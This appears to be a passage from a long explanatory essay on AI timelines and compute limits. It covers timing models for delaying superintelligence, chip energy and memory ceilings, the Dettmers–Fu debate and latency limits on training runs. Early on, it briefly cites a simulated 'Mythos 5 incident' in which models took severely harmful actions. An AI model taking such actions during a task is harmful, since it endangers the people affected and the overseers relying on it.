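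Readers also complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was, since he had chosen it to illustrate the point. The figure hardly affects the timing. Even with a lifespan of a billion years, the best wait at 50% risk and s = 0.1 would fall only from 9.5 years to 9.2. Whether superintelligence reverses ageing at all matters much more. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be 20 years, and at s = 0.01 it would be 74 years instead of none. The models also assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only rich people did, the average person would gain far less and the case for haste would be weaker.

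### How fast does safety improve?

The rate of safety progress is the most important number in all these timing models, and nobody has measured it. Bostrom tried a range of values. One can instead calculate how fast safety would have to improve for a delay to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10% today, waiting increases the life expectancy of people now alive only if the risk falls by at least about 20% a year. If the risk is 5%, it has to fall by about 37% a year. With Binder's aim and a hazard of 0.1%, waiting is worthwhile at a 10% risk if the risk falls by 0.9% a year.

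In the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, severely harmful actions were less than half as common in one model's successors as in the model itself. If the risk of catastrophe fell that quickly, a delay would be worthwhile on either view. But bad behaviour in one simulated case is a poor measure of that risk, and the newer models could do more damage if something went wrong.

That is also a problem for the models, which depend on the risk falling over time. It falls only if safety improves faster than AI becomes more dangerous. If companies keep building stronger systems during a delay, s could be close to zero or negative, and the delay would lead to deaths without making the launch safer. A delay that limits how capable the systems become while researchers work on them is much more likely to produce the progress these calculations depend on.

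## How close are AI chips to their physical limits?

Chip makers can keep improving their chips during a pause or slowdown, so the effect of a delay depends partly on how much improvement physics still allows. Every calculation on a chip gives off heat, and physics sets a minimum for how much. The best AI chips probably still give off about a hundred times the practical minimum. Memory is a more immediate constraint, because chips can already calculate much faster than they can fetch the numbers they need.

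### The minimum energy of a calculation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, or 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure releases heat because it turns two possible states into one. That lowers the entropy, or disorder, of the memory, and by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Ordinary circuits erase information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The other three pairs of inputs all produce 0, so the inputs can't be determined from an output of 0.

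Real transistors use far more energy than Landauer's bound. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects estimates of the energy needed to switch one logic gate in CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all processors. The estimates range from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, and even the lowest is about 35,000 times the bound.

Part of the gap exists because chips have to be reliable. Heat moves electrons at random, and the chance that a fluctuation carries one over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier at Landauer's bound, that chance is one half, so the stored bit would be useless. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, keeping errors below one a second requires a barrier of about 44 kT, or 64 times Landauer's bound.

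Ordinary circuits also waste the energy they store, which becomes heat each time a transistor switches back and its charge drains away. Adiabatic circuits could in principle recover most of that energy, but engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them.

The rest of the gap comes largely from wires. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length and to the square of the voltage, and the energy per centimetre hardly falls when transistors shrink. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading a bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

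### A ceiling for today's kind of chip

To estimate how efficient CMOS chips could ever become, Ho and colleagues added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

They then chose a range for each quantity, from very optimistic to fairly cautious.

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
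| Switches per operation, N (each also charges one wire) | 30 to 3,000 | The simplest 4-bit multiplier, with and without control circuits |
| Capacitance per metre of wire, C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | A tenfold improvement, or none |
| Wire length per switch, L | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | The smallest transistors that seem possible, or the industry's forecast for 2037 |
| Voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Today's chips use about 0.7 |

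The number of switches is one of the most uncertain quantities. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in a given cycle. Real chips carry much more circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

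The energy lost in wires scales with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut that loss twelvefold. But transistors leak a little current even when they are switched off, and they switch more slowly at low voltages, leaving more time for leakage during each operation. Several studies put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts.

Ho and colleagues drew values at random from these ranges many times and obtained a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. The work of multiplying two numbers digit by digit grows with the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation, whose numbers are four times as long, should use 16 times as much energy. That lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The table compares this 16-bit ceiling with the H100 and applies the same rule in the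 8-bit row.

| Precision | H100, operations per joule | Estimated ceiling | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207× |
| 8-bit | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 415× |
| 4-bit | no 4-bit units | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | – |

Most of the 3,000-fold improvement implied by comparing the H100's 16-bit efficiency with the 4-bit ceiling would come from using less precise numbers. The 8-bit row shows more room for improvement than the 16-bit row because halving the length of numbers only doubles the H100's speed, whereas the rule predicts a fourfold gain. Real chips use much of their energy in wires and control circuits, for which the rule is a poor guide.

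The estimate of 207 is very rough. Its standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the true figure has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 40 and 1,000. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval runs from about 15 to 2,900. The estimate also leaves out classes of hardware such as adiabatic circuits, chips that compute with light and chips that calculate inside their memory.

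The H100's 207-fold margin for improvement would last 12 or 21 years from its release in 2022, depending on which trend continues. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, while power use doubled only every 15 years. Efficiency would then double about every 1.6 years, which would give 12 years. Ho and colleagues cite a longer doubling time of 2.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic, which would give 21 years. The slower rate may be the better guide, because the faster one includes a one-time gain from adding special circuits for multiplying matrices.

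Energy is currently a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it at full power for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became free but no more efficient, the same money would buy only 11 times as much computing. If they also reached the 207-fold ceiling on efficiency and electricity prices stayed the same, it would buy roughly 2,300 times as much. At the 49% yearly growth in price-performance since 2023, chip makers would reach that limit in about 19 years.

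### Arithmetic outruns memory

A chip that is far from its energy limit can still sit idle while it waits for data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers but can move only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second to or from its main memory. The chip could do about 299 multiply-accumulates in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

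Neural networks can cope with this because they consist largely of matrix multiplications, which use each number many times. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiply-accumulates. If each number takes one byte (8 bits), the chip has to read two matrices and write one, moving 3n² bytes in total. That makes n/3 multiply-accumulates per byte, which reaches 299 when n is about 896. With smaller matrices, the arithmetic units have to wait for data. When n is 300, for example, they can work at most about a third of the time.

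With 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs half as many multiply-accumulates a second, or about 149 per byte. But each number takes up two bytes, so the smallest matrix that keeps the chip fully busy is the same size.

A chip uses the smallest share of its maximum arithmetic speed when a model writes a reply to a single user. Each new token uses every parameter once, so the chip does one multiply-accumulate for each byte it fetches and reaches about 0.3% of that speed. Companies therefore process many users' requests together, so the chip can use each parameter several times per fetch.

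In a 2023 buying guide, *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Tim Dettmers gives a simplified example of the delays inside a chip. Multiplying two 32-by-32 matrices on the kind of chip Nvidia sold in 2020 takes 235 clock cycles, 234 to fetch the data and one to multiply. Chips hide some of this delay by fetching the next block of data while they work on the current one. They also keep data they will soon need in caches, small memories close to the arithmetic units, but larger caches are slower because signals have further to travel. Even in training runs the size of GPT-3's, which use very large matrices, the arithmetic units were idle about half the time.

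Arithmetic has been speeding up faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years. At these rates, 16-bit arithmetic becomes about 130 times as fast in a decade but memory only 8 times as fast, so the matrices have to be 16 times as large on each side to keep a chip busy.

Chip makers can ease the memory bottleneck by adding memory bandwidth. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations* lists the same arithmetic speed for Nvidia's H200 as for the H100, but 43% more bandwidth, which lowers the smallest matrix the chip can multiply efficiently from about 896 a side to 625. Energy limits how much bandwidth they can add. At 5 picojoules a bit, the H100's memory traffic already takes about 134 of its 700 watts. Ten times the bandwidth would take 1,340 watts, nearly twice what the whole chip uses now. The memory bottleneck is therefore partly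 an energy problem, which more energy-efficient arithmetic would not solve.

### Dettmers's case that chips have stopped improving

*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, December 2025) builds a much larger argument on these facts. It criticizes people who write about superintelligence for treating computation as abstract when it is physical. A useful computation has to bring distant information together and then combine it. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. Memory therefore now fills almost all of a chip's area, and a chipmaker who added more arithmetic units could not supply them with data.

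He also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources, because the easy improvements come first and later ideas mostly refine earlier ones. In AI, better chips used to offset this. The computing a dollar could buy grew exponentially, so progress stayed steady without increased spending.

According to Dettmers, that stopped around 2018, when GPUs reached their best performance for the money. He attributes the gains since then to features that designers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that fetches data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks no such features are left and writes that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully". He expects better ways of connecting chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027. He gives AI "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left" before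 further growth becomes physically infeasible, which would be December 2027 at the latest.

The argument about precision is strong. Halving the number of bits, from 16 to 8 and then to 4, can double a chip's speed each time, but designers can do this at most twice more, since a number needs at least one bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues also think such gains cannot continue. They point out that "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, counts lower-precision operations as equal to higher-precision ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

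The dates fit less well. Del Sozzo and colleagues date Nvidia's introduction of 16-bit hardware and high-bandwidth memory to 2016 and of matrix units to 2017, all before the supposed peak. These features cannot explain improvement after 2018. If designers have found a new "one-off" feature every year or two for a decade, using up the current ones is only weak evidence that they will not find another.

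### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's summary in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), his main point is that developers waste most of the computing power they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, often use only about 20% of the available computing power, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together could bring another roughly tenfold improvement.

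Estimates of utilisation depend on the numerical precision they assume. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* calculates about 37% for the same DeepSeek model. The two figures are probably compatible. DeepSeek trained the model largely with 8-bit numbers, and its chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so 37% of the 16-bit speed is about 19% of the 8-bit speed.

The problem Dettmers describes also partly explains low utilisation. Both of Fu's examples are sparse models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Sparsity reduces arithmetic but splits the work into smaller matrices, for which memory is more often the bottleneck. In inference, memory usually limits speed, so single-digit utilisation is normal. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* suggests measuring the share of memory bandwidth in use instead.

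Better software can still greatly increase the output of existing chips. SemiAnalysis found that the output of one AMD chip running a new DeepSeek model rose 110-fold in 26 days. Much of that must reflect how badly the model ran at first, since a chip that already had reasonably good software could not speed up that much. Nvidia reports a more typical gain for training, where switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers made runs on the same machines up to 1.4 times as fast. If developers also tripled utilisation from 20% to 60%, the combined gain would be about fourfold. That would be useful, but it is less than an order of magnitude, and developers could make these improvements only once.

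Fu's second point is that the models of 2025 don't show what the hardware of 2025 can do, because developers had trained them on older chips. A leading training system of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicted that one site used by OpenAI would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 11 times the total speed of the 2024 system. It was therefore too early in late 2025 to conclude from the available models that scaling had stopped.

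When the two men discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Fu said AI agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that determine how well a model uses a chip. If so, some of the wasted computing power may now be easier to recover.

### The evidence so far

Price-performance is the clearest test of the claim about 2018. Dettmers's view fits its near-standstill until mid-2024 well, but not its doubling with the Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on the GB200, an early Blackwell chip, buys about 2.7 times as much computing as a dollar spent in 2023 on the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020.

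Lower precision explains little of this. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same at either precision. The later GB300 is a partial exception, because Nvidia made its 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster than the GB200's but left its 16-bit speed unchanged. By Epoch AI's figures, average price-performance rose about 2.4-fold between the second quarter of 2024 and the end of 2025. Counting the GB300 at its 16-bit speed reduces that to about 2.0. *Slowdown After 2028* reports a similar gain for 16-bit arithmetic alone, with the cost of the whole data centre included, as the cost of a quadrillion operations a second fell from about $45,000 with H100s to $22,000 with GB200s.

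The claim that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 is therefore wrong. But the way Nvidia achieved the improvement gives Dettmers some support. H100s were already close to the largest piece of silicon that chip-making machines can print, so for Blackwell Nvidia joined two pieces in one package. A GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, but only 1.25 times as fast per piece of silicon. It uses about 1,200 watts, so it is only about 1.5 times as energy-efficient as an H100. That leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement in efficiency before the estimated ceiling. Buyers got more performance for their money mainly because the price rose less than the amount of silicon.

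Price-performance therefore depends on Nvidia's profit margin as well as on physics. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as the GB300 on Epoch AI's measure, largely because Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make. Competition could lower prices even if chips stopped improving, but prices can also rise. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, estimated that Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips might cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell, because Nvidia sets prices by how much customers can earn. Rubin could then be a large technical advance but give buyers little more computing per dollar. Epoch AI's data end in December 2025, before Rubin could affect them.

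Dettmers's forecast about scaling has a year left to run, but so far the signs are against it. SemiAnalysis, in *Datacenters 2027* (2026), expected more than 50 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2027, although it later called 2028 less certain because of a freeze on permits in Texas. Dettmers also suggested that AI progress might be reaching a plateau, but METR's time horizons grew faster in 2026 than before. Neither fact refutes his view that progress now requires exponentially growing spending. Training costs were already rising 3.5-fold a year, and companies can sustain that only while investors fund it.

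Even if Dettmers is right about chips, it does not follow that AGI is impossible. He compares computers to the human brain, which he thinks cannot grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two larger brains. But a brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible at a small fraction of an H100's power. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. To rule out AGI, Dettmers would also have to show that it takes more computing than companies can assemble from chips much like today's.

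## How large can a single training run become?

Companies can speed up a training run by connecting more chips, but each extra chip helps less once moving data takes longer than calculating. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run on H100s loses efficiency beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that signal delays make a run beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP impossible in that time with any number of chips. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Research since 2024 suggests that developers can raise both limits, probably enough that money and electricity would constrain them first.

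### Four ways to divide the work

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the network, then calculate and apply corrections to the parameters. The network is a stack of layers, each with its own large matrices of parameters. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways for chips to share this work:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups combine their corrections once per step, for which each group has to receive about two numbers per parameter.
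- In tensor parallelism, chips split the matrices within a layer. Each chip has only part of the result, so the chips have to combine their results after every one or two multiplications. Developers use this method only between chips with very fast connections.
- In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds different layers and passes its output to the chip with the next ones. This takes little communication, but chips may have to wait for their turn.
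- Expert parallelism suits sparse models, whose layers contain many alternative sets of parameters, called experts. Each token uses only one or a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so the chips have to send each token's data to the right expert in every layer.

If eight chips form a pipeline and the whole batch goes through at once, only one chip works at a time, so developers split the batch into pieces. With 32 pieces, the chips are idle 18% of the time, and newer schedules remove nearly all of that idle time. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, which make memory the bottleneck inside each chip.

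Developers combine these methods because the total number of chips is the product of the number of ways each method splits the work, while the traffic from each method depends mostly on its own split. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, used 64-way data parallelism, 8-way pipeline parallelism and 8-way tensor parallelism across 4,096 chips.

Combining methods only postpones the problem. One chip's share of a matrix multiplication is like a cube, with the arithmetic as its volume and the data to move as its surface. If eight times as many chips share the work, each side of the cube is half as long. Each chip then does an eighth as much arithmetic but moves a quarter as much data, which is twice as much data per calculation.

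### What has to happen in sequence

Larger models give the chips more work to share, but some of it cannot happen in parallel. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and the software then works backward through the layers to calculate the corrections. Each training step also needs the parameters the previous step produced.

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. A widely used rule, the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with twice as many parameters then needs twice as many steps, unless the batch grows too.

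A batch is a sample of the training data, so the corrections it suggests are estimates. Doubling a small batch makes the estimates much more accurate, and the model can reach the same performance in half as many steps. Once the estimates are already accurate, more data per step hardly helps. The critical batch size marks this transition. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula that is equivalent to this pair:

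tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. D_min is the smallest number of tokens needed to reach a given performance, and S_min is the smallest number of steps. At the critical batch size, training takes 2D_min tokens and 2S_min steps. Quadrupling the batch size from there cuts the steps by only 37.5% but requires 2.5 times as many tokens, and therefore 2.5 times as much arithmetic.

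### Where efficiency falls

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. For three-month runs on H100s, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would need about six million H100s, four times the capacity of the largest data centre known to Epoch AI. The limit for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic speed improved more from the A100 to the H100 than connections and memory did. The simulation assumes that chips never fail, so real runs would do somewhat worse.

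This limit is gradual. Extra chips bring extra connections, so doubling their number still makes training roughly 60 to 70% faster. Better networks also help. Nvidia already sold a version of its H100 system with 4.5 times the bandwidth between machines. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this could raise the limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP, where latency becomes the constraint.

### The latency wall

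Latency limits a run because each matrix multiplication takes some minimum time, however little work each chip has. If the chips are to stay fully busy, training compute cannot exceed

T ≤ (1 / 960E) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)²

The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the training compute in MAC.
- E is the sparsity factor, the number of parameters in the model for each one that a token uses. It is 1 for a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter.
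- b is the batch size in tokens.
- L is the number of layers, each with two matrix multiplications in sequence.
- t_train is the length of the run.
- t_L is the shortest possible time for one matrix multiplication, including the delay in exchanging results between chips.

For a dense model with 100 layers (L), a batch of 4 million tokens (b), a three-month run (t_train) and a latency of 10 microseconds (t_L), b/L is 40,000 and t_train/t_L is about 7.9 × 10¹¹. Squaring their product, 3.2 × 10¹⁶, and dividing by 960 gives about 10³⁰ MAC, or 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

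Counting steps gives the same result. To keep a 100-stage pipeline full, the developer cuts each batch into 200 pieces. Each chip performs six multiplications per piece, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At 10 microseconds per multiplication, a step takes at least 200 × 6 × 10 microseconds, or 12 milliseconds. Three months allow about 660 million steps, which cover 2.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 130 trillion parameters. The bound contains a square because extra steps allow both more tokens and a larger model.

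A developer who accepts idle chips can do a larger training run. If each batch passes through the network as fast as possible, a step needs only four sequential multiplications per layer and takes 4 milliseconds. The run then has time for three times as many steps, and the model can have three times as many parameters, which raises the limit ninefold to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Beyond this limit, called the latency wall, extra chips do not help at all.

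Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds instead of 10. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and network delays are similar. Latency hardly matters in current runs. They estimate that a typical multiplication in Falcon-180B's training took about a millisecond, roughly a hundred times the 9-microsecond minimum.

### Which assumptions matter most

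Because of the square, small changes in the assumptions have large effects. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The table shows how single changes to the worked example would affect both latency limits.

| Change | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|
| Latency of 1 microsecond instead of 10 | 100 times higher |
| Batch of 25 million tokens instead of 4 million | 39 times higher |
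| Run of nine months instead of three | 9 times higher |
| 50 layers instead of 100 | 4 times higher |
| 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 | 10 times lower |
| Sparsity factor of 32 instead of 1 | 32 times lower |

Latency may be the hardest of these to improve. According to Epoch AI, it has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of chip performance since 2017. A tenfold reduction would bring latency to only a few times the delay of reading from a chip's main memory, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that present technology allows a larger reduction.

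The shape of the model is less certain. Wide models with few layers are easier to divide among chips than narrow models with many layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from models trained for a 2022 study that the number of layers grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. This trend reflects developers' choices and doesn't measure how much performance they would lose by using fewer layers.

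Batch size could have the largest effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, which nearly cancels the growth in layers. When they used a faster growth rate from a 2024 paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the point at which efficiency falls rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, but they consider that rate optimistic.

### Why runs cannot simply last longer

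Tripling the length of a run raises the latency limits ninefold. But Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last more than six months, because the model could be out of date by the time it is finished.

A simple calculation gives the best length. Suppose a developer has to release a model on a fixed date, and that the run uses the chips and methods available when it starts. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length t produces effective compute proportional to

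t × e^(−gt)

This is highest when the run length t equals 1/g. If price-performance improves 1.49× a year and algorithmic efficiency 10×, the best length is about 4.4 months. If algorithmic efficiency improves only 2× a year, the low end of Ho's range, the best length is 11 months. Epoch AI's limit of about nine months lies between the two. Developers can train for somewhat longer than the calculated length by adding chips or changing methods during the run, but their runs should still be shorter when hardware and algorithms improve faster.

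Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* allows for training runs of up to a year, a length that frontier runs would reach around 2029 on current trends. Extending a run from three months to a year would raise the latency limits only 16-fold, and developers can make that gain only once.

### How far away the limits are

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger unpublished runs may exist. The forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates about 10²⁷ FLOP each for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit speed.

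| Limit for a three-month run | FLOP | Years of 5× growth from 5 × 10²⁶ | Years of 5× growth from 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency starts to fall on H100s | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Latency prevents full utilisation | 2 × 10³⁰ | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Counting from December 2026, training runs would begin to lose efficiency around the start of 2029 and reach the wall in 2033. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to start falling in about three years.

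Growth may be slower than this. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times either figure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies have put much of their computing power into experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum essay, forecasts that a 2031 model will use only 11 times as much compute for its initial training as a 2028 model, which is growth of about 2.2× a year. At that rate, getting from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would take almost nine years instead of just over four.

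Cost is another reason to expect slower growth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. The latency wall is at 20 times that much compute, so computing would have to become far cheaper before a company could reach it.

### Larger batches

Since 2024, researchers have found that batches can grow faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on model size. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and reached the same conclusion with a different method. In both studies, the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. When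 Epoch AI put Zhang and colleagues' result into the simulator, the point at which efficiency falls moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If training compute grows 5× a year, runs would reach that point 5.4 years after Grok 4's run instead of 2.3.

The growth rate of the critical batch size is better established than the size itself. Zhang and colleagues call a batch critical when training with it takes 20% more data than the minimum, whereas Bergsma and colleagues use 100%. Under Bergsma and colleagues' formula, this difference alone changes the critical size fivefold. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) adds that researchers often look for a bend in a graph of steps against batch size, although a bend can also appear where returns are already diminishing.

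The critical batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) continued training partly trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using different batch sizes to see which made performance worse. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a small batch that they doubled twice. It needed 43% fewer steps than the original run and performed slightly better. But they could not say whether the levelling-off is compatible with the square-root rule, so extending that rule to runs thousands of times larger is risky.

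Better optimisers may allow even larger batches. An optimiser is the rule that turns estimated corrections into changes to the parameters. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while newer ones such as Muon and SOAP account for how the parameters in a matrix vary together. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) compared the three at Nvidia. Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. In one test, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and batches of 75 million tokens scored 74.0% on a broad test of knowledge, against 73.4% for AdamW with batches of 25 million.

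All of these models were sparse, which helps because most parameters are never trained on a very large batch. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the average expert receives only 1/32 of the batch. But sparsity also lowers the latency limits, because E is in the denominator. Raising the batch in the worked example from 4 million to 100 million tokens multiplies the limits by 625, but a sparsity factor of 32 reduces the gain to about 20. That would put the latency wall at about 4 × 10³² FLOP.

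Khona and colleagues' results cover runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They are good evidence that the old assumption of 4-million-token batches is out of date, but weaker evidence about how large the batches could be in a run of 10³⁰ FLOP.

Large batches also change which models are fastest to train. In Bergsma and colleagues' tests with large batches, 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter took less time and compute than 610-million-parameter models trained on 20. The smaller models were trained on more data, so they could use larger batches. This advantage would disappear near the latency wall, where a smaller model needs more steps and each step is no faster.

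### Reinforcement learning

The formula describes the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Frontier developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error on tasks. Thousands of copies of the model can attempt tasks on separate chips without exchanging data until they finish, so reinforcement learning is easy to spread over more chips. A company could therefore use more than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total to train a model without the loss of efficiency that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe.

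But in reinforcement learning, a model writes each attempt at a task one token at a time. Suppose the longest attempts take 100,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. A round that waits for those attempts takes more than half an hour, so a three-month run allows only about 3,900 rounds, compared with hundreds of millions of steps in the worked example. Developers can start the next round before the slowest attempts finish, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself. As tasks get longer, the time per attempt could limit reinforcement learning well before communication between chips does.

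### Training across several sites

Developers no longer need to fit a run into one data centre. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters of chips, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of sites across the United States could support a run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030 if the connections between the sites are fast enough.

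Data parallelism suits this arrangement because the sites only have to communicate once per step. Suppose two sites 1,000 kilometres apart share a dense run the size of Grok 4's, with 20 tokens per parameter and batches of 25 million tokens. The model has about 2 trillion parameters, and a three-month run allows almost five seconds per step. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to cross that distance in optical fibre, so the delay matters less than the amount of data. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to receive about 7 terabits (trillion bits) a second, which dedicated fibre can carry.

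Spreading a run over several sites makes it easier to find enough electricity, but it does not reduce the number of steps. At the latency wall in the worked example, a step lasts only 4 milliseconds. Light in fibre travels about 800 kilometres in that time, so sites more than 400 kilometres apart could not exchange a signal and a reply within one step. Distant sites can help a company reach 10²⁸ or perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP, but a run close to the wall would need its chips near one another, or a training method that synchronises them less often.

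## How fast can one AI system think?

A data centre with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, but it cannot make one copy think ten times as fast, because a copy's speed depends on steps that have to happen in order. Models in late 2026 write about 50 to a few thousand tokens a second, depending on their size and hardware.

### One token at a time

A language model bases each token on all the tokens before it, so it normally has to finish one before it starts the next. For each token, the chips have to read all the weights that the token uses from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the speed limit as memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. A phone that reads 77 GB a second can run a small model with 4 GB of weights at no more than 19 tokens a second, which is about what current phones achieve.

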